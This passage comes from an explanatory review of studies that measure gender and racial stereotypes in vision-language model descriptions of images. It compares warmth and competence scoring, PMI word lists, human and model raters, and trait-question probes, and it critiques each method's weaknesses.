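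The same researchers later extended the method from words to whole sentences, partly to account for negation. In *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022) put each seed word into a sentence such as "These people are always warm" and used those sentences' embeddings to define the scales.

The warmth and competence directions may still not be at right angles, so using opposites doesn't remove the trade-off. Fraser and colleagues addressed this with sentences that contain a word from each dimension. "These people are always smart and friendly" marks the point where both are high, and "stupid and cruel" marks the point where both are low. They then rotated the axes so that one represented warmth and the other competence. The closer the two directions are to a right angle, the closer $d$ is to zero. When $d$ is zero, the scores equal the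 raw similarities, so texts A and B would both score 0.30 on warmth.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024), in *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, replaced the name of the group with "these people" before computing an embedding, so that "Scientists are smart" and "Nurses are smart" would get the same score. Otherwise, the model's associations with the word "nurses" could have shifted the score. The words "his" and "her" could shift a caption's score in the same way, and Choi and colleagues describe no step to prevent this. Swapping the pronouns in texts A and B and scoring them again would be a simple test for this effect.

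The 2024 study also compared its scores with survey ratings of ten occupational groups. When Fraser and colleagues scored adjectives that the survey participants had written, the opposites scales matched the participants' ratings better than word counts did on most dimensions. Assertiveness was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.53. The participants rated farmers the least assertive of the ten groups, but farmers ranked second highest when scored from the participants' adjectives. This is a serious weakness for gender research, because assertiveness is central to the agentic stereotype of men.

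### Ratings of whole texts

Researchers can also ask people to read and rate each text. A reader could give both managers +2 for sociability and rate the man higher for competence without changing his warmth rating. A reader can also see that leading a team through a plan implies some competence, even though text A contains no word such as "capable".

Ayesh and colleagues tested how consistent such ratings are, using social media posts they had collected. Between four and seven people rated each post on each dimension, from −3 to +3, and largely different groups rated trust, sociability and competence. When the researchers split the raters at random, the two halves' average scores correlated at 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. All the raters chose the same number in only 3% of cases. Even with the scale reduced to low, neutral and high, two raters agreed 63% of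 the time on trust and on sociability, and 52% on competence. A study of captions would probably need more raters for competence than for warmth to get equally reliable averages.

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, researchers may want to use a language model instead. Ayesh and colleagues gave several models instructions close to those for the human raters, without worked examples. They also trained BERTweet, a much smaller language model, on part of the dataset. The table shows how often each model's score matched the human score exactly, with the share within one point in parentheses.

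| Rater | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common score | 22% (58%) | 26% (67%) | 24% (60%) |
| BERTweet, trained on the dataset | 35% (83%) | 46% (88%) | 36% (86%) |
| GPT-4o | 43% (91%) | 44% (92%) | 34% (80%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% (87%) | 31% (83%) | 28% (73%) |

On competence, GPT-5.2 barely beat the rule of always choosing the most common score, and it did worse than the older GPT-4o on all three dimensions. Giving the models worked examples often made them less accurate. GPT-4o's exact matches on competence fell from 34% to 24%. Many errors came from models defaulting to "neutral" or taking sarcasm literally. Choosing between only low, neutral and high was easier. GPT-4o without examples was right 86% of the time on trust and 80% on sociability, but only 63% on competence, where BERTweet reached 74%.

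Captions contain less sarcasm than posts about politicians, which should make them easier to rate. But they also vary much less, since most are mildly favorable, and the average scores for men and women may differ by far less than one point on the scale. Averaging thousands of ratings reduces random error but doesn't remove the rating model's stereotypes. If the model gives the same sentence a higher competence score with "his" than with "her", it can create a gender difference that isn't in the captions or hide one that is. Replacing gendered words with neutral ones before rating would reduce this risk.

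### Why sentiment is no substitute

Many earlier studies of bias used sentiment analysis, which measures only how positive or negative a text is. Choi and colleagues scored their descriptions with VADER, a rule-based sentiment program designed for social media, and compared the results with their projection scores. The correlation was 0.014 for competence and 0.189 for warmth, so sentiment accounted for almost none of the variation in competence scores and less than 4% in warmth scores. The researchers suspect that safety training partly explains the weak correlations, because it teaches models to avoid negative language about people whatever associations the models have learned.

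Ayesh and colleagues found much stronger correlations between sentiment and their human ratings, of 0.72 for trust, 0.73 for sociability and 0.61 for competence. The kind of text probably explains much of this difference. Political posts range from hatred to admiration, and people who hate a politician tend to deny them every good quality. Captions are nearly all pleasant, so they differ mainly in which good qualities they mention. Sentiment can be misleading even for political posts. One post comparing Donald Trump to Hitler got −3 for both trust and sociability but +2 for competence.

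Choi and colleagues' low correlations do not show that the projection score is accurate, since random numbers would also be unrelated to sentiment. The formula may have helped produce these low correlations, because it removes part of what warmth and competence words have in common, and general praise is probably a large share of that. If embeddings varied equally in every direction, and sentiment correlated equally with both raw similarities, the formula would halve those correlations when $d$ is 0.6. Human ratings of a few hundred captions would help to show how much of the difference between sentiment and the projection scores is real.

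## Do models describe women as warmer and men as more competent?

Most of the models Choi and colleagues tested described men as warmer and women as more competent. The researchers asked eight models, released between 2023 and early 2025, to describe every picture in BASIC, and scored each description for warmth and competence with their projection formulas. They then paired pictures of men with pictures of women of the same race, in the same color and scene, and compared the scores. Men scored lower than women on competence in all eight models, and the difference was significant in seven. Men scored significantly higher on warmth in six.

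Meta's Llama 3.2 11B, for example, described women as more competent on average and men as warmer. Its t-statistic for men compared with women was −35.93 on competence and 28.65 on warmth. A t-statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as significant. Because it grows with the number of pairs, a modest difference can produce a very large value. BASIC contains 9,180 pairs of a man and a woman. Dividing each t-statistic by the square root of that number gives an effect size of 0.38 standard deviations for competence and 0.30 for warmth. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman gets the higher competence score in about 65% of pairs, and the man gets the higher warmth score in about 62%.

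The pairs also aren't independent, because each of the 510 scenes appears 18 times, in six races and three colors. In the worst case, all 18 pairs from a scene would show the same difference, leaving only 510 independent observations. Llama's t-statistics would then shrink to −8.5 and 6.8, which would still almost never occur by chance.

Choi and colleagues write that men scored warmer in every model except Qwen 2.5 72B, where the difference was not significant. But their table shows that women scored warmer in Qwen 2.5 7B (t = −6.05), as the classic stereotype predicts. This exception is less secure than the main result, since the same worst case would reduce the t-statistic to −1.4.

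Men's lead on warmth is more surprising than women's lead on competence, because hardly anyone believes that men are the warmer sex. A model that makes women sound slightly more competent could be reflecting current opinion. Americans who see a difference in competence now tend to favor women, and the six words that define competence here, such as "capable" and "intelligent", mostly concern ability rather than assertiveness.

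### Running the formulas backwards

The trade-off in the projection formulas could explain some of this contrast. The size of the trade-off depends on *d*, the similarity between the warmth words and the competence words, which Choi and colleagues do not report. Their results still limit the possible raw similarities, because each raw similarity equals the score for that dimension plus *d* times the score for the other.

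If the two scores vary by about the same amount from pair to pair, the t-statistics can stand in for the average differences. For Llama 3.2 11B, the raw gaps between men and women are then proportional to:

$$\text{warmth gap} = 28.65 - 35.93\,d \qquad\qquad \text{competence gap} = 28.65\,d - 35.93$$

A positive number means that the descriptions of men are closer to the words in question.

| Assumed value of *d* | Raw warmth gap | Raw competence gap |
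|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.7 | −35.9 |
| 0.3 | 17.9 | −27.3 |
| 0.6 | 7.1 | −18.7 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | −13.0 |
| 0.9 | −3.7 | −10.1 |

Women's lead on competence holds at every value of *d* below 1. Men's lead on warmth shrinks as *d* rises and disappears at about 0.8. The value for Nicolas and colleagues' dictionaries is about 0.9. At that value, the descriptions of women would be closer to both sets of words, and women would score as colder only because of the trade-off.

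Models that show the same reversal could also have quite different raw similarities. If *d* is 0.6, the same calculation puts Pixtral 12B's descriptions of women closer to both the warmth and the competence words than its descriptions of men. InstructBLIP 13B's descriptions of men would be closer to the warmth words, and its descriptions of women would be no closer to the competence words than those of men.

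Choi and colleagues' word lists suggest that *d* is well above zero. To find the warmth words typical of each group, they kept only words whose similarity to the warmth vector was at least 0.5 in either direction. One of the words they kept for women was "confident", which is also one of the six words that define competence, so the two vectors probably overlap a good deal.

The results for color and race show the same opposition between the two scores. In all eight models, descriptions of blue images scored lower on competence and higher on warmth than those of red images, and descriptions of Asian people scored higher on competence and lower on warmth than those of Middle Eastern people. Choi and colleagues explain the color result by cultural associations, such as blue with calm and red with determination. The stereotype content model would also suggest many mixed stereotypes. But the trade-off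 between the scores makes opposite results weaker evidence of a mixed stereotype than they appear. The trade-off doesn't produce opposite results every time. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B's descriptions of blue images scored lower than those of white images on both dimensions.

### Compliments on appearance

Women's higher competence scores could come partly from remarks about their appearance. Choi and colleagues give "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty" as examples of competence words typical of women, and "distinguished", "responsibility" and "intellectual" as examples for men. They take these lists as support for the finding that women scored higher, but most readers would probably think the men sounded more competent.

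"Graceful" is on the list because its embedding is similar to the competence vector, so calling a woman graceful probably raises her competence score. Embedding models learn words from the contexts they appear in, and "graceful" often appears in praise of skilled people, such as dancers. A model that compliments women's looks but not men's could therefore make women score as more competent without mentioning any ability.

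This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the words typical of women clearly concern ability. Choi and colleagues measured how typical each word was with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a word's frequency in one group's descriptions to its frequency overall. Women appear in half of the pictures, so a word used only for women is about twice as frequent in their descriptions as it is overall, which gives it the maximum PMI of about 1. In Llama 3.2 11B's descriptions, "graceful" reaches this maximum, so the model used it only for women. "Capable" has a PMI of 0.848, which means that about nine in ten uses described women. "Competent" has a PMI of 0.565, or nearly three in four.

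Some of the evidence also supports the result for warmth. Llama 3.2 11B used "trustworthy", one of the words that define warmth, only for men. But Choi and colleagues do not report how often each word appeared, and a word used only for men would get the same PMI whether the model used it twice or two hundred times. Part of the reversal may be real, but the lists do not show how large that part is.

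### Differences in the pictures

Even if readers agreed that the descriptions made the women sound more competent and less warm, the cause might be differences in the pictures rather than the models describing them. Choi and colleagues' example of an image prompt asks for "a confident and professional doctor" in a hospital corridor, and only the words for race and gender change between versions. The image generator may still draw a confident woman differently from a confident man, for example with a firmer stance or without a smile. A model that described both pictures accurately would then call the woman more confident and the man friendlier.

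The editing step could introduce such changes. The researchers set its strength to 0.7, on a scale where 0 returns the original picture and 1 ignores it, and they did not mention facial expression in their instructions to the generator. To check whether the pictures differ, researchers could ask people to rate how confident and friendly the men and women look, without showing them any descriptions. They could also score descriptions of standardized, unsmiling faces.

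### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations don't exclude one another, but they predict different results in three fairly cheap tests:

| Test | If the descriptions really differ on both dimensions | If the formulas create the warmth gap | If compliments on appearance create the competence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish *d* and the raw similarities | Men are closer to the warmth words and women to the competence words | Men's lead on warmth disappears or reverses | Women are still closer to the competence words |
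| Remove words about appearance and score the texts again | Both gaps remain | Both gaps remain | Women's lead on competence shrinks |
| Have people rate a sample with gendered words removed | Raters find both gaps | Raters find no lead for men on warmth | Raters find no lead for women on competence |

Choi and colleagues could publish the raw similarities without collecting new data, because they had to compute them to get their scores. Removing gendered words before scoring would also show whether pronouns affect the results. Until someone runs these tests, the finding that women score higher on competence is better supported than the finding that men score higher on warmth, which could easily be an effect of the method.

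### Competence words for White men

Word counts give a different result, at least for White people. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used Nicolas and colleagues' dictionaries to count competence words in LLaVA-7b's replies to the SocialCounterfactuals images. They counted words for incompetence separately, so "incompetent" did not add to a person's competence total.

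Each set of images showed the same scene with 12 different people, a man and a woman from each of six racial groups. White men made up 8% of the images, but their descriptions had the most competence words 29% of the time, about three and a half times their share.

Men did not come out ahead in every racial group. White, Asian and Indian men drew more competence words than women of the same race, but Black, Latino and Middle Eastern men drew fewer. The counts for doctors and mechanics show how large these differences can be:

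| | Doctors: women | Doctors: men | Mechanics: women | Mechanics: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 14 | 14 | 24 | 31 |
| Black | 16 | 11 | 29 | 18 |
| Indian | 15 | 23 | 21 | 31 |
| Latino | 22 | 20 | 40 | 29 |
| Middle Eastern | 20 | 13 | 30 | 24 |
| White | 13 | 25 | 27 | 41 |
| Average of the six groups | 16.7 | 17.7 | 28.5 | 29.0 |

Howard and colleagues call these figures mean counts, but a reply of five keywords can hardly contain 41 competence words. The comparisons between groups are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

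White men had higher counts than White women in every occupation the researchers list except broker and software developer, where the counts were equal. The pattern extends beyond jobs that people associate with men. Among nurses, White men had a count of 23 and White women had 12.

In the bottom row of the table, the averages for men and women across the six racial groups are almost equal, but they hide large differences in how the model treats the two within most of those groups. White male doctors had nearly twice the count of White female doctors, while Black male mechanics had well under two thirds the count of Black female mechanics. A study that reported only the averages would find almost no gender difference.

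The same problem could affect the results from BASIC. Choi and colleagues pooled six racial groups in each gender comparison and did not report the gap for each race. So we can't tell from their t-statistics whether White women also scored as more competent than White men, or whether White men scored higher but large gaps in other groups outweighed this.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Choi and colleagues asked for an objective description of the person. Howard and colleagues told LLaVA-7b that they were studying how Americans perceive different groups and weren't interested in its personal beliefs. They then asked for five keywords describing "people like the person in this image", which is close to asking for a stereotype. A model could answer this prompt by describing White men as competent because it has learned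 that Americans see them that way, and still describe an individual White man no more favorably than anyone else.

The two studies also measured competence differently. The dictionaries cover assertiveness as well as ability, and Americans still tend to consider men more assertive. That might explain why the word counts favor men more than the projection scores do, but not why they favor women in three of the six racial groups.

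The language model inside the system is a less likely cause. LLaVA-7b and InstructBLIP 7B both use Vicuna-7B, which is derived from Meta's Llama. In Choi and colleagues' test, InstructBLIP 7B gave women much higher competence scores than men. The two systems differ in their other components and training, so the comparison doesn't rule out a difference between models, but the shared language model evidently doesn't determine the direction of the gap.

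A direct test would give the same model both prompts for the same images, score the replies with both methods, and report the results separately by race. It should also count warmth words, because Howard and colleagues had dictionaries for warmth but focused on competence in their results. Their word counts therefore can't be used to check the surprising finding that men scored warmer.

### Body type and age

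In their larger study, Howard and colleagues used a more neutral prompt, which asked for five keywords describing the characteristics of "this person" and did not mention American opinion. They also removed common words such as "the" from each reply and divided each count by the length of what remained. For each occupation, they recorded which group of people received the fewest competence words.

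All the models used the fewest words about competence when describing obese and old people. In replies from LLaVA-Gemma and InstructBLIP, obese people had the lowest average number of these words in half of the occupations. The keywords and other texts that models produced for obese people help explain this. For example, words unusually common in InstructBLIP's replies about obese Latino people included "unprofessional", "unmotivated" and "incompetent".

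Where gender made a visible difference in this analysis, models usually used the fewest competence words for men. LLaVA-Gemma, LLaVA-13b and InstructBLIP used fewer for tattooed men than for other groups. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested on only eight occupations, used the fewest for tattooed men in most of them. InstructBLIP used the fewest for obese men. These results fit women's higher competence scores in BASIC better than they fit LLaVA-7b's preference for White men.

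The ranking of racial groups also changed. With the prompt about American opinion, Latina women had some of LLaVA-7b's highest counts. In the larger study, Latino people were among the groups with fewer competence words, along with Asian, Middle Eastern and Indian people. The larger study also covered more models and corrected for length, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the change. Still, the change suggests that a result from a single prompt may not be a fixed property of the model.

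The word counts record only the lowest group, not the size of the gaps, so they can't establish that body type or age matters more than gender. Howard and colleagues' numerical ratings allow a more direct comparison for body type. They asked models to rate each person's job performance from 1 to 10 based only on the picture. Skinny men and women received similar ratings, as did obese men and women, but obese people of both genders received lower ratings than skinny people.

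Age and body type are therefore also confounders in ordinary photographs. Researchers comparing men and women would need to match the two groups on both, or report results separately for each age group and body type.

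## Which adjectives recur for men and which for women?

Two captions can have the same warmth and competence scores but contain praise for quite different qualities, so researchers also compare the words. They had found gendered patterns in image software before vision-language models became common.

### Image tags and image searches

Commercial tagging services return a short list of labels for a picture, such as "hair" or "official", instead of a description. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) tested Google's service on the official portraits of members of the US Congress. These portraits suit a comparison of men and women because everyone has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, usually in front of a plain background.

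Google's service returned far more physical-trait labels for women and more occupation labels for men. After adjusting for age, race and party, Schwemmer and colleagues estimated 5.3 physical labels per woman and 1.8 per man, compared with 3 occupation labels per woman and 4.7 per man. Men got occupation labels such as "white collar worker", "spokesperson" and "military officer". The only occupation label that women got more often was "television presenter".

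Most of Google's labels seem to have been correct, since people who checked its labels on another set of pictures usually agreed with them. The bias came from which correct labels the service returned. It gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and almost none of the men, although women were only about 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. It also gave the label "smile" to over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men, although the researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. They caution that people often disagree about what counts as a smile, but the gap in the labels is much larger than the gap they counted. Captions could similarly make women sound friendlier than men by mentioning women's smiles and leaving out men's.

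Amazon's and Microsoft's services had similar biases. Amazon's service labeled some of the women "girl" and "kid", although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. Microsoft's labels for women included "kitchen" and "cake", neither of which was in the picture.

*Competent Men and Warm Women* (Otterbacher, Bates and Clough, 2017) studied image search, which goes from words to pictures rather than from pictures to words. It compared the gender of people in the photos that Bing returned for "person" and for searches about character traits. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) report that in this study women appeared more often in searches for warm traits, such as "kind" and "emotional", and men in searches for agentic traits, such as "assertive". Despite the 2017 paper's title, assertiveness is a form of agency rather than competence, and most people still see men as more agentic than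 women.

Unlike taggers and search engines, vision-language models write sentences. Over thousands of descriptions, they use so many different words that researchers need a statistic to pick out the ones typical of each gender.

### How pointwise mutual information works

The statistic that Choi and colleagues used, pointwise mutual information (PMI), has this formula:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}; \text{group}) = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{group})}{P(\text{word})}$$

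Suppose a model writes 1,000 descriptions of women and 1,000 of men, each 50 words long, and uses "elegant" 30 times for women and 10 times for men. The word's frequency is 30 in 50,000 (0.0006) for women and 40 in 100,000 (0.0004) overall. The ratio is 1.5, so the PMI for women is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58. For men the ratio is 0.5 and the PMI is −1. A word that is equally common for both genders has a PMI of 0.

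When the two groups are the same size, any word that the model uses for only one gender gets the maximum PMI of 1, however rare the word is. A word that appears in only one description, of a woman, would therefore rank above "elegant", which the model used 40 times and clearly more often for women.

As a result, rare words dominate the top of any list sorted by PMI, and many can get there by chance. If a word appears three times and gender makes no difference, there is a one in eight chance that all three uses are about women. Among 200 such words, about 25 would have the maximum PMI for women and another 25 for men, more than enough to fill a top 20 for each. Researchers can avoid this by excluding words below a minimum count, but Choi and colleagues describe no such cutoff.

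Their PMI scores suggest that some of the listed words were very rare. When the groups are equal, the share of a word's uses that were about one gender is half of 2 to the power of the PMI, so a PMI of 0.58 means about 75%. In Llama 3.2 11B's descriptions, "cheerful", "trusting" and "kindness" all have a PMI of 0.425 for women, which comes to two thirds after a small correction because this model apparently wrote slightly more about men. Words with hundreds of uses would rarely share such a simple fraction, so each of these may have appeared only three or six times. In Pixtral 12B's descriptions, "distinguished" and "responsibility" both come to six sevenths for men, which could mean six uses out of seven in a set of 18,360 descriptions.

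### Words that recur across models

A word is better evidence when several models use it more for the same gender, because chance would seldom tilt a rare word toward the same gender each time. For each of their eight models, Choi and colleagues list the 20 words with the highest PMI for men and the 20 for women, once among words similar to their competence vector and once among words similar to their warmth vector. The table below shows some of the words that recur most. The number of models given for each word is a minimum, because it leaves out models where the word just missed the top 20.

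| Word | Type of list | Models (of 8) | Share of uses about that gender, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More typical of men** | | | |
| lively | Warmth | 8 | 54–83% |
| distinguished | Competence | 6 | 75–100% |
| good | Warmth | 6 | 56–86% |
| welcoming | Warmth | 6 | 54–80% |
| intellectual | Competence | 5 | 61–82% |
| responsibility | Competence | 5 | 64–86% |
| **More typical of women** | | | |
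| confident | Warmth | 8 | 54–66% |
| graceful | Competence | 7 | 69–100% |
| elegant | Competence | 7 | 74–88% |
| beauty | Warmth | 7 | 61–96% |
| poised | Competence | 6 | 68–90% |
| assistant | Competence | 6 | 63–100% |
| strong | Competence | 6 | 60–78% |
| warm | Warmth | 6 | 56–78% |
| competence | Competence | 5 | 73–82% |

The competence words for men mostly suggest intellect and standing, while many of those for women describe how someone looks or moves. However, "distinguished," one of the words for men, can also describe appearance, usually that of an older man with gray hair.

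Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight saw the same pictures. If the image generator gave some of the men gray beards and the matching women dark hair, several models might call those men "distinguished" because of the gray beards. Repeating the test on another set of images would show which adjectives still recur for men or for women.

Words that appear on only one model's list deserve much less weight, because a reader could pick among them to support almost any account of how models describe men and women. InstructBLIP 7B used "formidable" mostly for women, and Llama 3.2 90B did the same with "commanding". Llama 3.2 11B used "loving" and "generous" more often for women, and "courage" and "credibility" more often for men.

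### "Confident" women and "lively" men

The lists contain clear exceptions to the usual stereotypes, which associate agency words such as "confident" and "strong" with men. "Confident" was more common for women in all eight models, though never by more than about two to one. "Strong" was more common for women in six models and for men in the other two, InstructBLIP 13B and Qwen 2.5 72B. "Competent" appears on the women's lists of four models and "capable" on those of three, and neither appears on any list for men.

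The pictures may explain part of this, since each picture of a woman in the set was made by editing a picture of a man and may have kept his pose. "Confident" can also describe how someone carries herself rather than how sure she is of her abilities. In *How LLMs See People*, Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves asked Llama 3.2 11B for objective descriptions of 1,000 celebrity photographs and told it not to make subjective judgments. It still wrote that one woman's "demeanor exudes confidence and poise". "Confident" and "poised" may recur for women partly because the model uses both to praise their bearing.

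Roxo and colleagues also grouped Llama's 100 most frequent words by how often they appeared within five words of each other. "Woman" was grouped with "elegance", "attire", "style" and "professional", and "man" with "face", "shoulders", "expression" and "neutral". This loosely fits the recurrence of "elegant" for women, but the researchers did not compare adjectives by gender, and they note that "woman" and "man" add little to the themes of their groups. Female celebrities may also have been wearing more elegant clothes.

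Their method would work poorly for some models. In 300 descriptions of the same kind of photograph, Qwen 2.5 72B rarely used gendered words, so few adjectives could appear next to one. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem because they sort descriptions by the gender of the person pictured, whether or not the text mentions it.

The warmth lists are harder to interpret. "Lively", "good" and "welcoming" tend to be more common in descriptions of men, which fits the surprising result that those descriptions scored warmer. But "warm", one of the words that define the warmth vector, was more common for women in six models and for men in only one.

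Neither result is strong evidence about character unless the words describe the person. As in word counts, "warm" may refer to the lighting and "lively" to a room. "Heated", which appears on the women's warmth lists of four models, seems to describe a temperature or an argument. The men's lists include "flavorful" and "tasting", which presumably come from the pictures of chefs and bakers. In InstructBLIP 13B's descriptions, only 34 different words were similar enough to the warmth vector to qualify, including "delicious", "plain" and "stylish". That count follows from the published lists, which extend far enough down the ranking to include words with negative scores.

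Researchers could solve much of this problem by extracting whole phrases and keeping only adjectives that modify the person. They would then count "a warm woman" but not "a woman in warm light."

### Looks and job titles

Comments on appearance are the most consistent feature of the women's lists. Besides "beauty", "elegant" and "graceful", InstructBLIP 7B's list includes "attractive" and Llama 3.2 11B's includes "flattering". Schwemmer and colleagues found a similar focus on appearance in Google's labels for members of Congress, but "beauty" and "attractive" express a judgment of a woman's looks, while Google's label "hairstyle" only draws attention to them.

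The models described men's appearance too. "Slicked", which almost certainly describes hair, is on the men's warmth lists of four models, and both Llama models used "attired" more for men. These words describe grooming and clothes but don't imply that the man is good-looking. The lists can't show whether models write more about women's appearance overall, because they include only words that resemble the warmth or competence vectors. A count of all appearance words, including neutral ones such as "hair" and "jacket", would answer that question.

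Compliments probably also affect the tone of the descriptions. VADER, a sentiment program that Choi and colleagues used as a comparison, rated descriptions of women as more positive in all eight models. The differences were small, roughly 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations as calculated from the published t-statistics. A test for only negative language about women would therefore detect no problem, even if the extra praise was mostly for their looks.

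The most worrying word on the women's lists may be "assistant", which Choi and colleagues do not discuss. Six models used it more for women, and InstructBLIP 13B used it only for them. It appears on none of the lists for men. Every woman in these pictures has a male counterpart in the same scene, and none of the 102 occupations is an assistant's job, so the models seem to have given some women a lower-ranking job than the picture was meant to show. Google's service similarly labeled women in the portraits of Congress "television presenter" and men "spokesperson".

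"Assistant" also shows a weakness in how the researchers selected words. It counts as a competence word because its embedding is close enough to the competence vector, perhaps because assistants are supposed to be capable and efficient. Calling a surgeon an assistant could therefore raise her competence score while lowering her apparent rank. Strong conclusions would require reading the descriptions that contain the word, since it may be rare and may sometimes refer to a second person in the scene.

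### Words that depend on race as well as gender

Choi and colleagues' lists for men and women combine six racial groups, so a word could be on the women's list only because models use it heavily for women in one of those groups. Howard and colleagues also used PMI, but they looked for words typical of narrower groups, such as Black women or Indian men.

The maximum PMI score rises with the number of groups. In a study of 12 equal-sized groups (men and women from each of six races), a word used for only one group is 12 times as frequent there as it is overall, so its PMI is log₂ 12, or about 3.6. A score of 1 is unremarkable in that study but is the maximum when comparing two equal-sized groups, so readers can't compare PMI scores across studies without knowing the number and size of the groups. Dividing the descriptions among more groups also leaves fewer in each, which makes the problem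 with rare words worse.

Many words with a high PMI are harmless, so Howard and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out those that could reinforce a stereotype about the group. When they checked its choices by hand, they judged about four in five to be stereotypical (a precision of 0.82). Precision doesn't measure how many stereotypical words GPT-4o missed. Words such as "elegant" or "poised" would be easy to miss, because they sound like compliments and are a concern only when a model reserves them for women.

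The most offensive wording also varied a good deal by race. Howard and colleagues scored the replies with Perspective, software that estimates how toxic a text is, and looked at the sets of matching pictures in which one description was much more toxic than another. For all five openly available models they tested, the most toxic description was of a Black man or woman in 40–50% of these sets, although Black people appeared in only about 17% of the pictures. A single word list for all women would mix such descriptions with compliments to other women, and might show only the compliments.

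### More uniform stories about women

A model can also stereotype women without using any word unusually often, by describing them all in much the same way. Suppose it writes that one man repairs boats, another teaches chemistry and a third runs a bakery, while three women all start the day with coffee, go to an office and do yoga in the evening. Nothing in the women's stories is insulting or unusual, but the model has given the men more varied lives.

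Lee and colleagues tested how uniformly models write about different groups. They showed each model standardized images of unsmiling faces and had it write 50 short stories per person about a typical day. Researchers can measure uniformity by comparing the embeddings of every pair of stories about a group. The 500 stories about ten White women, for example, form about 125,000 pairs. If their average similarity is higher than that of the stories about ten White men, the model has written more uniformly about the women.

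All four models in the study wrote more uniform stories about women than about men. Their stories were also more uniform for people whose faces human raters considered more typical of their gender, which suggests that the models respond to how feminine or masculine a face looks as well as to its gender category.

Psychologists have often found that people see members of other groups, and of groups with less power, as more alike. The models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men, which fits that pattern, but they also wrote more uniform stories about White people than about Black people, which does not. The race result may arise because White Americans are a default in the models' training text, so that a White face prompts a generic story. That would not explain the result for women, since men are more usually the default.

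The faces could also contribute. If the 20 men looked more varied than the 20 women, for example because some had beards, the stories about them might vary more too. A larger set of faces, with ratings of how similar they look to one another, would help separate the variety in the pictures from the variety the models add.

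## What do models say when asked directly about a person's traits and skills?

Captions are nearly always polite, so they reveal little about which faults a model associates with men or with women. A model that never writes "arrogant" in a caption might still call men arrogant more often than women when asked directly. Researchers check this with trait questions, which are closed questions about the person in an image.

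### Twenty traits and 21 skills

In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach and colleagues asked 22 openly available models about the traits and skills of the people in the 5,000 photographs of their VL-Gender set. They asked about ten positive traits, such as "friendly" and "wise", and ten negative ones, such as "greedy" and "lazy". For skills, they searched a collection of résumés for common phrases containing "ability to" and kept 21 that no photograph could confirm, such as the ability to work under pressure.

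In a typical prompt, the researchers asked the model whether the person in the image was honest and gave it the lettered options "yes", "no" and "unsure". They varied the wording and shuffled the options so that a model's preference for one phrasing or for the first option would not determine the result.

They recorded the probability the model assigned to the letter for "yes", rather than its final answer, and compared the average for men with the average for women. If a model gives "friendly" an average probability of 62% for women and 55% for men, it will usually answer "yes" for both, but the seven-point gap still counts. They called a gap significant at p < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce one at least that large less than once in a thousand tries. This rules out most flukes, but with 500 men and 500 women from one of the five image sources, a small gap of about 0.2 standard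 deviations is enough.

In 21 of the 22 models, more than 60% of the traits showed a significant gap between women and men. The traits that leaned most toward women, meaning that "yes" was more probable for women, were "friendly", "creative", "enthusiastic", "generous" and "passionate". "Moody", "arrogant", "stubborn" and "irritable" leaned toward men. Of the ten traits that leaned most toward men, eight were negative and the other two were "humble" and "wise".

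Among the skills, communicating effectively, maintaining consistency, multitasking, planning effectively and following protocols leaned most toward women. Only leading and working under pressure leaned consistently toward men. Girrbach and colleagues describe this as five skills for women and two for men, but their main chart shows only five skills for each gender, and they write elsewhere that the models attributed most of the 21 skills to women. The Bunny models were an exception and attributed more of the skills to men.

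### Ability and assertiveness

Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the skill results don't follow the usual stereotype, which associates men with agency and women with communion. Some results do fit it. Leading, which is agentic, leaned toward men, while following protocols, which involves deferring to others, and interacting with individuals, which involves being sociable, leaned toward women. But multitasking, planning and maintaining consistency also leaned toward women, and the researchers class these as agentic. They consider effective communication ambiguous because it can take sensitivity or initiative. The models also didn't generally favor men on working independently, although people in earlier research did.

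Much of the conflict disappears if ability and assertiveness count as separate qualities. Multitasking and planning show ability, while leading and coping with pressure are closer to assertiveness. This split matches Eagly and colleagues' polls, in which women now lead on competence and men on agency. The models' answers are therefore closer to current opinion than the comparison with agency and communion suggests, except on working independently.

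The table sorts the items in this way. The sorting takes some judgment, and several items don't fit well anywhere.

| | Leaned toward women | Leaned toward men |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Friendly, generous, interact with individuals | Humble |
| Low warmth | | Arrogant, irritable, moody, selfish, greedy |
| Ability | Creative, multitask, plan effectively, maintain consistency | Wise |
| Assertiveness | | Lead, work under pressure, stubborn |
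| Hard to place | Enthusiastic, passionate, communicate effectively, follow protocols | Lazy, unreliable |

Women score higher than men on both warmth and ability. In Choi and colleagues' scores for free descriptions, women also lead on ability, but men lead on warmth. The two studies used different models and pictures, so the contradiction doesn't show which is right, but it adds to the doubts about men's lead on warmth.

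### Good words and bad words

Words for low warmth are also unpleasant in general. The models might associate men with coldness in particular, or they might be more likely to accept any negative word about a man than about a woman.

A second test by Girrbach and colleagues helps distinguish between these explanations. They chose 24 adjectives that an earlier analysis of a large text collection had found writers apply mostly to men or mostly to women. The models consistently linked eight of them more strongly to women, all positive: "pleasant", "gentle", "charming", "romantic", "courteous", "chaste", "virtuous" and "brave". They linked ten more strongly to men, and only "powerful" was positive. The four linked most strongly to men were "sullen", "weird", "notorious" and "awful", although writers use all four more often about women.

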